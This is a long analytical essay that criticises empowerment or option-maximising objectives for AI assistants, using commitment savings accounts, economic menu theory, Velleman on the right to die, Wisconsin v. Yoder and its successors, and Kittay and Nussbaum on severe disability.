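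Bad luck probably doesn't explain the defaults. Almost every client either stopped straight after the opening deposit or completed the plan, whereas illness or a lost job would have interrupted some people halfway. John suggests that many clients knew they were prone to temptation but underestimated how prone. For example, suppose that on the day a deposit is due, skipping it is worth 200 pesos to a client. A penalty of 250 pesos would make her pay in, but with a penalty of 150 she would skip the deposit, lose the 150 pesos and save nothing. 80% of clients chose the lowest penalty the contract allowed. People who understood their own weakness better were less likely to sign, and less likely to default if they did.

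This gives defenders of empowerment some support. An assistant that treated each signature as proof of what the client wanted would have helped more than half of the clients who signed to lose a day's wage. But if John is right, some of them needed a stronger lock and others needed none, and counting options would not show which were which.

### When a longer menu is worse

Economists have formal theories of both attitudes. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), Kreps studied how people rank menus from which they will choose later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, so that A ≽ B whenever A contains everything in B. Given one further condition, he showed that a person with this attitude behaves as if she were unsure of her own future tastes:

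U(A) = average over possible tastes s of [max over x in A of u_s(x)]

Here u_s(x) is how much a person would like item x if she turned out to have taste s. Suppose a woman books a restaurant a week ahead, with a 60% chance of wanting fish and a 40% chance of wanting soup. If getting what she wants is worth 1 point, a restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.6, one that serves only soup is worth 0.4, and one that serves both is worth 1. Adding a third dish cannot lower the restaurant's value, because she can ignore it. An assistant that does not know what she will want can reason the same way on her behalf.

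Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow a person to strictly prefer the shorter menu. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, they require only that the two combined fall somewhere between them: A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B. Together with standard axioms of choice under risk, this gives the formula

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The function u measures how good an item is in her calm judgement, and v measures how strongly it tempts her. The last term is the pull of the most tempting item on the menu, which she bears whether or not she gives in.

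Suppose a client has 1,000 pesos, which she can keep for her daughter's school fees in June or spend on a phone. Let the fees have a u of 10 and no pull, and the phone a u of 4. A locked account leaves only the fees on the menu, and an ordinary account leaves both.

| Pull of the phone (v) | What she does with an ordinary account | Value of the locked account | Value of the ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
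| 0 | Pays the fees | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Pays the fees after a struggle | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | Buys the phone | 10 | 4 |

In the second row, paying the fees scores 10 and buying the phone scores 4 + 3 = 7. She pays the fees, but subtracting 3 for the effort of resisting the phone leaves 7. In the third row, the phone scores 4 + 8 = 12, so she buys it, and subtracting its pull of 8 leaves 4.

The woman in the second row wants an option removed even though she expects to resist it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to find such people. Before her subjects began a tedious task, she asked whether they wanted access to a story while they worked. A random draw then gave access to some who had preferred not to have it, so she could observe whether they read the story. A quarter to a third of the subjects fitted the pattern.

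As in Kreps's theory, a new action can never lower channel capacity, because capacity is a maximum over all mixtures of actions, including those that leave the new one out. The measure is stricter than Kreps's theory, though. Under his theory a diner may be indifferent to an extra dish she would never want, but an assistant that maximises her empowerment will value every extra dish she can tell apart from the others. In the savings example, the ordinary account gives the client 1 bit of empowerment and the locked account gives her 0, however strongly she is tempted to use the phone.

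### Options that harm without being used

An option can also harm people who feel no temptation to take it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin collected cases in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1988), and Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), combined them with the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining. In one of Schelling's examples, a union leader cannot persuade his members to approve a pay cut. Management knows he has nothing to concede, so it may settle without one. If the members authorise a cut, management may insist on it, and he must then choose between the cut and a strike. Either is worse for him than the settlement he could have had without the authority to accept a cut.

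Dworkin's night cashier is safer if he cannot open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. The problem is subtler for Dworkin's dinner guest, who must either go or refuse once she is invited. She can no longer simply be absent, as she is on every other evening, and that may have suited her best. Green's *Dworkin on Choice* discusses a much graver case, prenatal tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome. When parents can take a test and end the pregnancy, having a child with the condition becomes their decision. People find this decision terrifying, and society may feel freer to leave parents to bear the consequences alone.

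An empowerment objective can account for the case of the cashier if its model of the world includes robbers, because he would have no options if they killed him, but it cannot account for the case of the invitation. Before the invitation arrives, the only possible outcome is that the guest is absent without having had to refuse. Afterwards she can go or refuse. Her empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 even though she has lost the outcome she liked best, because the formula measures only how many outcomes she can choose between.

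Velleman applies this reasoning to the right to die. He favours euthanasia in some cases, and he assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose it by mistake, but he still thinks a general right to it would harm some of them. A patient who is given the option is now alive by choice rather than by default, and the relatives who bear the burden of her illness may expect her to justify staying alive. If she thinks they will find her reasons weak, and their company is what makes her life worth living, dying may become her best choice. She would have been better off without the option. Velleman compares this to a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour, where men fight because refusing would disgrace them. An effective ban would protect them because they would no longer have to refuse a duel to avoid fighting.

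Asking people first whether they want an option does not always solve the problem. A student who hears "Would you like me to offer you extra lessons?" learns what his teacher thinks of his work as surely as if she had offered them.

An option can also benefit people who never use it. According to a post on the BMJ blogs, the legal option of assisted dying can comfort a woman who intends to live, because it frees her from the fear of being trapped in pain, and it makes her decision to live more voluntary. This is as plausible as Velleman's account. Which account fits a patient depends on her family and her fears, which a count of her options leaves out. Velleman doubts that any general rule could identify the patients who would benefit, so he would at most permit doctors to offer euthanasia and never require them to.

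A defender of empowerment could accept all these cases as exceptions and still hold that more options are better on the whole. That may be good enough for a government setting policy for millions of people, but an assistant at a bedside has to decide what to offer one patient, who may be one of the exceptions.

### Can empowerment make room for the lock?

One reply is that choosing to limit your own options is itself a use of power, so an assistant meant to empower people should offer them ways to do it. The Philippine account seems to have given some women more power. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with low bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered a locked account of their own. A likely reason, drawn from Schelling, is that a husband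 gains nothing by demanding money his wife can't withdraw.

An assistant guided by channel capacity, however, would have no reason to offer a saver the account and some reason to talk her out of it. The measure assumes that she can carry out any plan she likes, so she could already have the school fees in June by leaving her money alone. The lock adds no outcome to the two she could already reach, and once she signs she can reach only one.

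However far ahead the assistant looks, the ordinary account offers every option that the locked one does and more. Savings can open up options later. School fees may lead to a career for the client's daughter, and saving for a fiesta may spare the family the high-interest loan that families often take from moneylenders to pay for one. But the measure counts these gains for the ordinary account too, because it assumes that the client could have saved the same money there. A client who wants her savings only for one good party is like the pilot who wants to land and never fly again.

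Heitzig and Potham's measure does better, because it uses a model of how people actually behave and already favours shorter menus for people who make mistakes. Suppose that a client who means to keep her money until June succeeds 40% of the time without a lock and every time with one. If the money is not locked up, she can certainly spend it today. With ζ, the parameter for reliability, set at 2, each possible purchase in June adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum without the lock and 1 with it. Each possible purchase today adds 1 without the lock and nothing with it. If we ignore delays, her power is then:

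| Possible purchases on the list of goals | Ordinary account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| One today, one in June | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |
| One today, three in June | 0.57 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Three today, three in June | 1.80 bits | 1.58 bits |

The robot will favour the lock only if the list has at least a fifth more uses for the money in June than today. Discounting for delay would raise that requirement. The answer therefore depends on who wrote the list, and it would be the same whether or not the client wants to save.

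The error model also leaves out the effort of resisting temptation, because that effort is not a mistake. The woman who pays the fees after a struggle would pay them with or without the lock, so the robot would conclude that the lock takes away one of her two goals and gives her nothing. But by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the lock is worth 3 points to her because it spares her the struggle. The error model also cannot explain the harm to Velleman's patients, who are assumed never to make mistakes.

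### Wanting something not to be possible

Heitzig and Potham's robot can represent the goal "I want my savings out of reach until June" if the states in its model record whether an account is locked.

But that goal is only one entry on the list, and each thing the client could buy before June is another. Suppose there are three such purchases. Before she signs, she can reach any of the four goals, which gives her 2 bits of power. After she signs, she has reached one and lost the other three, which gives her 0 bits. By this measure she is better off while she can still lock the account than after she has locked it, so the robot has a reason to keep her undecided for as long as possible.

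Her wish is harder to represent if the robot is looking after the money, because her access then depends on what the robot would do if she asked for it. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would make binding commitments about its behaviour when it could, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. A robot that can bind itself could in principle do what the Green Bank did. But in their proof it commits to the policy that gives people the most power, which need not be to refuse her. They also assume that a person's possible goals do not depend on whether the robot has committed itself. That leaves out a client whose goal is that the robot should be unable to give in.

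### Safety for its own sake

The savers and the union leader gave up options to get something else, such as money for school fees or a fiesta, or a better wage. Other people may want the security itself. Suppose a widow puts her house in a trust so that nobody, including her, can sell it while she is alive. She has never been tempted to sell, her sons are not pressing her to, and she doesn't expect the trust to make her richer. She just likes knowing that the house cannot be sold.

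The widow ranks one certain outcome above two certain outcomes, and raising ζ or ρ (the parameter for avoiding gambles) cannot produce that ranking. No permitted setting of the parameters would make the trust count as a gain in her own power.

The neutral defence of empowerment relies on the claim that people need room to pursue whatever they want, and her case is also a counterexample to that claim. A defender can answer that she may change her mind, which is a good reason to warn her and perhaps to have her wait a month before she signs. If she still wants the trust after that, an assistant that counts it as a loss to her is acting on a theory of the good that she has considered and rejected.

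Velleman argues that we can value a patient's autonomy either by trying to give her as many effective options as possible or by respecting her, which means acting only for reasons we could rationally share with her. Respecting her does not always mean giving her more options. An assistant designed on that principle could leave the widow's trust and the saver's lock in place without deciding whether they were wise. The principle is also a value premise, but it does not rank a flexible life above a settled one. The designer would still have to decide when a lock should open. To open one, the Green Bank required a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof of a move, and a client who lost her job in May would have had none of these.

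## Wisconsin v. Yoder: a community that wants to hand on its way of life

The widow who puts her house in a trust limits only her own options, but parents who raise a child in a strict tradition also limit the child's, starting long before the child can agree or object. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a case about Amish parents who kept their children out of high school. The Amish are Christians who live apart from the modern world, mostly as farmers, without cars, telephones or television.

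### Two more years of school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy stopped sending their children after eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed an arrangement already used in Pennsylvania, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and kept a journal of their farm and household work. The state superintendent rejected this as not equivalent to an ordinary education. A county court then fined the fathers $5 each.

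The Amish wanted their children to read, write and do arithmetic so that they could study the Bible and deal with their neighbours. They objected to high school because it encourages competition and worldly success, and because it takes teenagers away in the years when they would learn farm work and prepare for baptism. The Amish baptise people in late adolescence, when they are old enough to promise to keep the church's rules. The fathers believed that sending their children to high school would endanger the whole family's salvation. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish life, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States.

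Wisconsin argued that education prepares people to take part in politics and support themselves, and that children who later left the Amish would be ill-equipped for life outside. Finally, it argued that the state should be able to give a child a secondary education even if her parents objected, because a ruling for the parents might let them close off her chance to choose between the Amish life and any other. This last argument comes closest to the case for empowerment.

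Six of the seven justices who took part sided with all three fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed that education serves citizenship and self-reliance, but he thought another year or two of high school would add little to eight grades of school and training on the farm. The Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years. He called the worry about children who leave the community "highly speculative" because the state had no figures for how many did. He also expected employers to welcome their practical skills and habit of hard work.

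Burger replied that the argument about choice would apply equally to every church school, and that a state that added two years of school to protect a child's choice would itself go a long way towards deciding her religious future. He was right that any school-leaving age affects her choice, but that doesn't mean eight grades and ten affect it equally.

He also wrote that a law can treat everyone alike on its face and still violate the state's duty of neutrality if it burdens a religion too heavily. But the protection covered only religion. If the Amish had rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, they would have lost the case and had to send their children to high school.

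### The children's own views

Justice William Douglas agreed with the majority that Frieda Yoder's father should be exempt, because Frieda had testified that she left school for her own religious reasons. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, and he wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from them before exempting their fathers. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish to become one. He thought it would be practical to ask every school-age Amish child in the state, since there were only 256. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents without regard to what any child wanted, and it left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school.

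Douglas also cited some of the figures that Burger found missing. Hostetler had seen 30% of members leave one Pennsylvania church, and others had reported rates of up to 50%. Justice Byron White accepted that many children left and thought the state could legitimately try to give them an alternative. He found the case close but voted with the majority because eight grades had already given the children basic literacy and the law required so little more schooling.

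Asking the children is better than ignoring them, especially when a child disagrees with her parents. But if a girl of 14 has lived only among the Amish, that upbringing will shape her answer, just as two years of high school would. An AI assistant that asked her what she wanted would face the same difficulty.

### From high school to storybooks

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court gave *Yoder* a much wider reach. A school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into its elementary schools. In one, a girl fears losing her favourite uncle when he marries his boyfriend, but ends up enjoying the wedding. The board at first let parents withdraw their children from lessons that used the books, then stopped allowing this. Muslim and Christian parents sued. The justices ruled six to three that, while the lawsuit continued,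 the board had to warn these parents about the books and excuse their children from the lessons.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, read *Yoder* as a general principle that protects parents from policies that substantially interfere with a child's religious development. On his reading, a school could interfere in this way without making a child say or do anything against her faith, if an adult she trusted would present same-sex marriage to her as something to celebrate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that *Yoder* concerned parents whom the state had forced to act against their religion, under a law that threatened a whole community's survival. She argued that exposure to an idea does not stop anyone from practising a religion, and that Alito's test would let parents object to a picture book that tells girls they can do anything.

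Alito and Sotomayor disagreed, in effect, about whether a child can lose anything by learning of an alternative that other people welcome. By the channel capacity measure she can't, because she can still reach every outcome she could reach before. Alito's view is more plausible for a five-year-old than for an adult, and he accepted that it matters how old the child is and whether the school presents the material neutrally. By that reasoning, an AI assistant that mentions other ways of life would be less objectionable than one that praises them, though a small child might not notice the difference.

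The Supreme Court came closer to Douglas's question in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026). California required school staff to get a child's consent before telling her parents about her gender identity. In an unsigned opinion (quoted in Education Week, 2026), the majority found that this interfered with the parents' right to guide her religious development more seriously than the storybooks had. California had given weight to the child's wishes, as Douglas recommended, but the parents still won at this stage.

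Parents have had less success with vaccines. New York ended its religious exemption for schoolchildren in 2019 after a measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told a federal appeals court to reconsider its ruling against the schools in light of *Mahmoud*. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. The Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), but the dispute could return to the Supreme Court (Wooten, *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the Court refused a Maine father's emergency request for an exemption, though his lawsuit continues (Inquisitr, *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious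 exemption*, 2026). Burger's opinion in *Yoder* had already excluded cases in which a parent's decision endangers health. Because an unvaccinated child can infect others, these rulings are weak evidence of how far courts will protect a tradition from new options.

The legal scholar L. Joe Dunman notes in an abstract that *Mahmoud* based the parents' right only on the free exercise of religion (Legal Theory Blog, *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions*, 2026). Thoreau would therefore still have no claim under it.

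### An open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg used *Yoder* to argue that a child has a "right to an open future". Some rights belong to a child before she can use them, and adults hold them in trust for her. A baby cannot yet walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Feinberg thought that education should give a young person as many opportunities as possible, so that she can choose the life that suits her. This is very nearly an empowerment objective for children. Even so, he doubted that it settled the case against the Amish. He thought that two extra years of school open so few careers in a modern economy that the damage to the community might well outweigh the benefit to the child.

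William Galston objected to the ideal behind such arguments. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), he distinguished a liberalism that values autonomy, meaning the critical examination of one's life and society, from one that values diversity, meaning room for groups that live differently. He traced the first to the Enlightenment and the second to the religious toleration that followed the Reformation. A state that promotes autonomy favours people who live by critical reflection over those who live by faith or custom, so Galston preferred diversity and supported the Amish.

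But he also insisted that people must be able to leave. They need to know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing and have the skills to take part in at least one of them. Meeting these conditions takes a good deal of schooling. A girl who meets them all has most of what Feinberg wanted for her, so the two philosophers disagree less about what schooling children need than about why they need it.

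Kymlicka's reason, which is close to Buchanan's defence of primary goods, is that people can be wrong about their ends and need to be able to revise them. He would let a minority protect itself from outside pressure, but would not let it restrict its own members' basic liberties. One of his examples is a Canadian case, *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), about a colony of Hutterites, who own everything in common. The colony expelled members who had joined another church and refused them any share of the property they had worked for. The court sided with the colony, so members could change their religion only by giving up that property.

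Communitarian philosophers doubt that people stand back from their ends in the way these arguments suppose. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that everyone starts life as somebody's daughter or son, in a particular town and trade, and that what is good for a person depends partly on these roles. Michael Sandel argued that some ties help make people who they are, and that people discover these ties rather than choose them. He applied this to the US Supreme Court's 1985 decision to strike down a Connecticut law that let workers take their sabbath off. One justice pointed out that every employee would like to pick a day off. Sandel thought this confused a duty with a preference. If this is a confusion, Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom involves it too, because it counts a free Saturday for worship and a free Saturday for football as one goal each.

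This is a serious objection to describing a devout life as one choice from a set of options, but it is weaker as an argument against giving people a way to leave. MacIntyre accepted that a person may rebel against the community that formed her, and the Amish who left had been as deeply attached to theirs as anyone.

### Obedience as an achievement

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood spent two years in the 1990s with women in Cairo who met in mosques to study Islamic texts and train themselves in piety. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she describes a woman who was not shy by nature but believed that God required modesty, and so practised behaving shyly until she felt shy. Another woman found it hard to get up for the dawn prayer, and a friend told her to look at how carelessly she behaved during the rest of the day. Mahmood compares such women to a pianist who submits to years of drill under a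 teacher to play well. She argues that scholars who look for agency only where women resist authority will miss what these women accomplish.

So would an empowerment measure. Suppose a woman gets up for the dawn prayer on half of all mornings and, after a year of effort, on 99% of them. Her channel capacity stays at 1 bit a morning, because she can always either get up or stay in bed. Her effective empowerment, which depends on how unpredictable she is, can be as high as 1 bit at the start but no more than 0.08 bits at the end, so her success looks like a loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure could rise because she reaches a goal more reliably, but it would rise just as much for a woman who trained herself to sleep through the call to prayer.

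The women's obedience does not seem to be an adaptive preference, because they lived in a large city among people who had chosen otherwise, and one of them defied a husband who thought her too devout. Their example also helps the defender of empowerment, because it shows that a demanding tradition can attract people who know the alternatives.

### Whose power, and for how long?

An AI system advising Wisconsin would first need a rule for whose power to count. High school would probably increase the daughter's power, because it opens careers to her. Her parents would lose some power, because they want her to grow up Amish and every career that draws her away makes that harder to achieve. A measure that counts only individuals does not count the community's power separately.

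Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality would usually favour the child. Suppose the mother and father have eight options each and the daughter has two. With ξ at 1, the robot tries to minimise the sum of the reciprocals, which is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.75. If high school gives the daughter six options but leaves each parent with four, the sum falls to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6, or about 0.67. The robot would send her to school even though this halved her parents' options. The justices reached the opposite result in 1972 by treating the parents' religious freedom as the right at stake, and neither ranking of parents and child follows from the idea of power.

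The effect of compulsory attendance also depends on the time horizon. Over two years, it takes away the option of learning at home on the farm. Over ten years, it adds possible careers. Over sixty, if Hostetler was right, it might leave the girl's grandchildren with no Amish community to stay in. Under the impatience axiom, with γ_r at 0.95 a year, power sixty years from now has about 5% of the weight of power today, and this discounting is a poor fit for a tradition whose members care above all about handing it on.

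The loss to those who stay depends on how many others leave. If Amish couples have six children each and half the children leave, three remain for every two parents, and the community still grows. If five in six leave, it halves with each generation. Hostetler testified that the Old Order Amish had grown gradually over fifty years despite their losses, so it was uncertain whether their survival was at risk, as he feared. But departures can change a community long before it disappears. Suppose 100 families agree to rebuild one another's barns after a fire, and a barn costs $200,000. Each family pays $2,000. If 60 families leave, the remaining 40 must pay $5,000 each. An assistant that helped the 60 find work in town would have made the old life more expensive for the 40, though they could still choose it.

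### "She can still choose tradition"

The defender's best reply is that a woman with an education can still become an Amish farmer, but she could not easily become a doctor without one. If we are unsure which life she will want, we should educate her, because that mistake is easier for her to correct. The reply is particularly strong in this case because the Amish reject infant baptism. They want a promise from someone old enough to make it, and the promise means more if that person could have gone elsewhere. Douglas also cited high rates of leaving, and the many people who left needed skills for life outside the community.

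The asymmetry is real, but schooling closes off some options too. According to the Amish, the teenage years are when a person learns to enjoy physical labour and finds her place in the community. Someone who spends those years in a classroom can still take up farming at 20, as she could the violin, but she may never be as much at home in it. She also cannot choose to have grown up without seriously considering another life.

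Some traditions depend on people not considering alternatives. Imagine a village where daughters look after their elderly fathers at home, and nobody thinks of this as a decision. An AI assistant tells each family about a good care home nearby. Every daughter can still keep her father at home, and most do. But each now has to decide, and her father knows it. Velleman's patients suffered from an option of their own, whereas here the daughters' option also affects the fathers, who were offered nothing. The villagers can keep up the outward practice, but they can no longer give or receive care that nobody has weighed against an alternative.

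The defender can answer that some of the daughters may have been miserable for years without knowing that they could ask for help. Hearing about the care home would let them get that help, and an outsider cannot tell in advance which daughters they are. That is a good reason to tell people about the care home once, but a weaker reason to remind a contented daughter every month, as an assistant might do to keep the option in her mind.

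Other traditions depend on leaving being hard. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that strict churches use burdensome rules, such as distinctive dress, to keep out people who would enjoy the community's help without contributing. An assistant that made leaving easy could weaken the trust on which that help depends. But the difficulty of leaving also holds people who have good reason to go, like the expelled Hutterites. It seems fair to ask who agreed to the penalties for leaving. The Amish shun members who leave after baptism but not young people who were never baptised. An adult who chooses baptism resembles the saver who locks her account, and an assistant can respect both decisions. A child of 14 has made no such promise, and her parents' commitment is not a reason to make it equally hard for her to leave.

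### Which kinds of neutrality survive

Wisconsin had no option that was neutral in its effects. Two more years of high school would have drawn some children away from the Amish, and the exemption kept some in the community who would otherwise have left.

An empowerment objective keeps neutrality of treatment only in a formal sense. It would widen every child's options by the same rule, just as Wisconsin's law applied the same school-leaving age to every child. But high school leads a stockbroker's son towards the life his parents expect, and it led Frieda Yoder away from the life her parents expected. An assistant could partly offset this by teaching farming as readily as chemistry, but it could not supply the neighbours who make an Amish life possible. Losing them is the kind of loss that Schwartz and Nagel had in mind.

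Empowerment has a better claim to neutrality of justification, because the argument from ignorance is strongest for children. Nobody, including the girl herself, knows what a girl of 14 will want at 30. A designer can give her a way to leave the community for that reason, without believing that a chosen life is better than an inherited one. The designer must still hold that her future wishes matter more than her parents' present ones. The Amish fathers would reject this judgement, but it concerns who should decide about her life and doesn't rank the lives she might lead.

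This reasoning supports a minimum, such as literacy, some knowledge of other ways of life and a means of earning a living outside. White thought that eight grades came close enough, and reasonable people could ask for ten or twelve. The reasoning does not support giving the young woman as many options as possible. Once she can leave, each further option does less to protect her against a wrong guess about her future, but it may still draw people away from the community. A designer who wants to keep adding options must also believe that a life with more choice is a better life, and Galston thought a liberal state should not impose that belief. A system built on it would keep showing her ways to leave after she had been baptised.

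## Severe disability and deference to chatbots: people who depend on others

Schooling allows an Amish girl to decide later how she wants to live, but some people will never make such a decision. Sesha Kittay is one of them. Her mother, the American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, wrote about her in *Love's Labor* (1999) and *Learning from My Daughter* (2019). *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay 2011) describes Sesha at 40, with severe intellectual disability, mild cerebral palsy and seizures. She cannot speak, read or write, and she needs help to do anything for herself. She loves music, baths, good food, company and affection.

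Sesha gets nearly all of these goods through other people, who put on the music, run the bath and respond to her smile. The case for empowerment assumes that a person needs some power to get whatever she wants. Sesha gets much of what she wants even though she can bring about very little herself.

### Dependence as a normal part of life

Many disabled people have fought for independence. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined it as making one's own decisions, with or without help carrying them out. On this view, an attendant works like an artificial limb. An empowerment objective fits this definition well because it counts the outcomes a person can bring about, whether she uses her own hands or tells an attendant what to do.

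Kittay thinks the movement achieved a great deal, but she doubts that independence should be the standard for a dignified life. That standard leaves out people like Sesha, who have difficulty making choices in the first place. It could also lead people to treat the carers who do the washing and dressing merely as a means to someone else's independence. Nor is anyone independent throughout life, since everyone begins as an infant, most people fall ill at some point, and many become frail. A person without a disability is therefore only "temporarily abled". Kittay concludes that a society should plan for dependence from the start, for the sake of carers as well as the people they look after.

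Kittay also argues that dependence can be good in itself. The comedian Richard Pryor said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him, because he could no longer cross a room without help and so learned to trust people for the first time. But the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People complained that professional help had turned many of its members into passive recipients, and Kittay accepts that unjust institutions create a lot of needless dependence. She recalls the psychologist Carol Gilligan's finding that some high-school girls contrasted dependence with independence, while others contrasted it with isolation. A measure of what a person can do by her own actions captures only the first contrast.

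MacIntyre reached a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Patheos' *MacIntyre's Revelatory Argument About Disability* quotes his complaint that moral philosophers write as if they were always healthy and rational, and think of disabled people as "them". In a passage that For Work / Against Work reproduces, he says that to flourish, people need both the virtues that let them reason independently and the virtues that let them acknowledge how much they depend on others. They acquire these virtues by giving and receiving help. MacIntyre therefore values independence but denies that anyone could achieve it alone.

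### Nussbaum on Sesha, Arthur and Jamie

In "Disabled Lives: Who Cares?", a 2001 essay for The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum agrees with much of this, including Kittay's criticism of Rawls. In Rawls's theory, competent adults with roughly similar needs choose the principles, and he leaves the care of anyone else to a later legislative stage. His primary goods are what fully cooperating citizens need, so they don't include care during long periods of dependence. Nussbaum would add such care and restate the whole list as capabilities.

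Nussbaum reads Kittay as arguing that care should replace liberty as the main aim of politics, and she disagrees. Her ten-year-old nephew Arthur has a form of autism and Tourette's syndrome. He knows a great deal about machines, but his mother cannot leave him alone for a minute in a shop. Nussbaum hopes that he will one day hold a job, vote and write his own story. She also describes Jamie Bérubé, a boy with Down syndrome who answered "Big" when his teacher asked what he wanted to be when he grew up. Nussbaum writes that in an earlier period Jamie would probably have died as a baby or gone to an institution that gave him no chance to develop.

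Arthur and Jamie are among the best cases for an empowerment objective. Nobody could say in advance how much either boy would be able to do, and an assistant that assumed he would always need looking after might have helped make that true. Pfeiffer (2001) gives a related warning in *'Disabled Lives'*, a reply to Nussbaum. Many people regard him as severely dependent because he uses a wheelchair, but he writes that he and his wife take care of each other, as most married couples do.

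In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that a just society owes everyone a threshold level of each central capability, however little they can contribute in return (Silvers and Stein, *Disability and the Social Contract*). This gives Sesha a strong claim to help. But the central capabilities include planning one's own life, which Sesha will never do. According to Commonweal's article *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum's approach implies that people who cannot do such things lack some of the powers appropriate to a dignified human life. Kittay holds instead that being able to give and receive care is as much a source of dignity as being able to reason. An assistant that judged Sesha's life by her power would be siding against Kittay.

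### Two dresses and a lamp

Suppose a woman with disabilities like Sesha's spends the day with music, a warm bath and people who love her, and her carers arrange all of it. If nothing she does changes the day, her channel capacity is zero bits, as it would also be if the staff of an institution left her in a bare room.

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same problem. In a simple case they work through, a person scores 0 bits if the same outcome follows whatever she does, and less than 0 if the outcome is random. Suppose the woman's carers surprise her each Saturday with one of four outings, picked at random. With ζ, the reliability parameter, set at 2, she scores −2 bits, which is lower than the 0 bits she would score if her carers left her in the bare room every Saturday.

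Their formula also requires predicting what a person would do if she had each possible goal. That makes sense for someone who makes plans. But nobody knows what Sesha would do if she wanted a lamp to be blue, or whether she could want that, so a designer would have to invent the numbers.

Nussbaum mentions that Sesha loves pretty clothes. Suppose her carer holds up two dresses each morning and can tell which one she wants 60% of the time. With ζ = 2, this choice gives her log₂(2 × 0.6²), or about −0.47 bits, whereas putting her in the same dress every day gives her 0. Offering two dresses counts as a gain only if she gets the one she wants more than about 71% of the time. A carer might well offer the choice anyway because the two of them enjoy it.

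When the robot can give her a choice that she makes reliably, it errs in the opposite direction. Suppose it can install a switch that changes the colour of a lamp, so that she has two options instead of one. Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality gives great weight to a gain for someone with so little power. With ξ at 1, the robot would give her the switch even if that reduced 55 other people from a thousand options each to a hundred. It would also do so if that reduced her mother from four options to two, though the daughter might take no interest in the lamp. Kittay could object on the mother's behalf, since she argues in *Disability, dependency, and care*, a Careful Thinking interview, that carers need care and public support themselves.

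A severely disabled woman might be delighted by a switch that started her favourite music, and some of her delight might come from working it herself. Her carers could find this out by watching her. But then their evidence that the switch was good for her would be her enjoyment, not the extra bit of empowerment it gave her.

Designers turn to empowerment because people's wants are hard to infer and their options seem easier to count. Sesha's family, by contrast, can say with some confidence what she likes but would struggle to list what she can bring about.

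### Does care protect the power she has?

A defender can answer that care keeps Sesha alive and the dead have no power, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would make sure she ate well and took her seizure medicine. This is true, but an institution could provide that much without anyone showing her affection. Nussbaum distinguishes such minimal custodial care from the companionship and love that Sesha needs to flourish in her own way.

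The claim that a good carer increases Sesha's power is more persuasive. Sesha cannot tell anyone where it hurts, so how much difference she can make depends on how well other people read her. Suppose a woman like her can express only yes or no. If a stranger reads her correctly 60% of the time, her answer carries at most 0.03 bits of information. If a carer who has known her for years reads her correctly 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits. Kittay similarly argues that the work of caring goes badly without a caring attitude, because only someone open to another person can understand what that person needs.

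This explains part of the value of a familiar carer, but it treats the carer only as a means of getting messages through. A machine that read the woman correctly 95% of the time would raise the figure to 0.71 bits. On this measure, replacing her parents with the machine would count as an improvement, and a hug she had not asked for would count for nothing. A designer could add "being with her mother" to the list of possible goals, but under Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom it would count no more than "having a blue lamp".

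The defender could instead limit the objective to people who can make choices and use another standard for everyone else. This seems sensible and would spare Sesha the lamp, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Jamie's case shows the harm of setting it too low, and many people would need different limits at different times. A man with dementia might still be able to choose his own breakfast when he can no longer manage his savings. The designer would also need an account of what is good for people outside the limit, which a measure of power cannot provide.

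### People who ask Claude what to do

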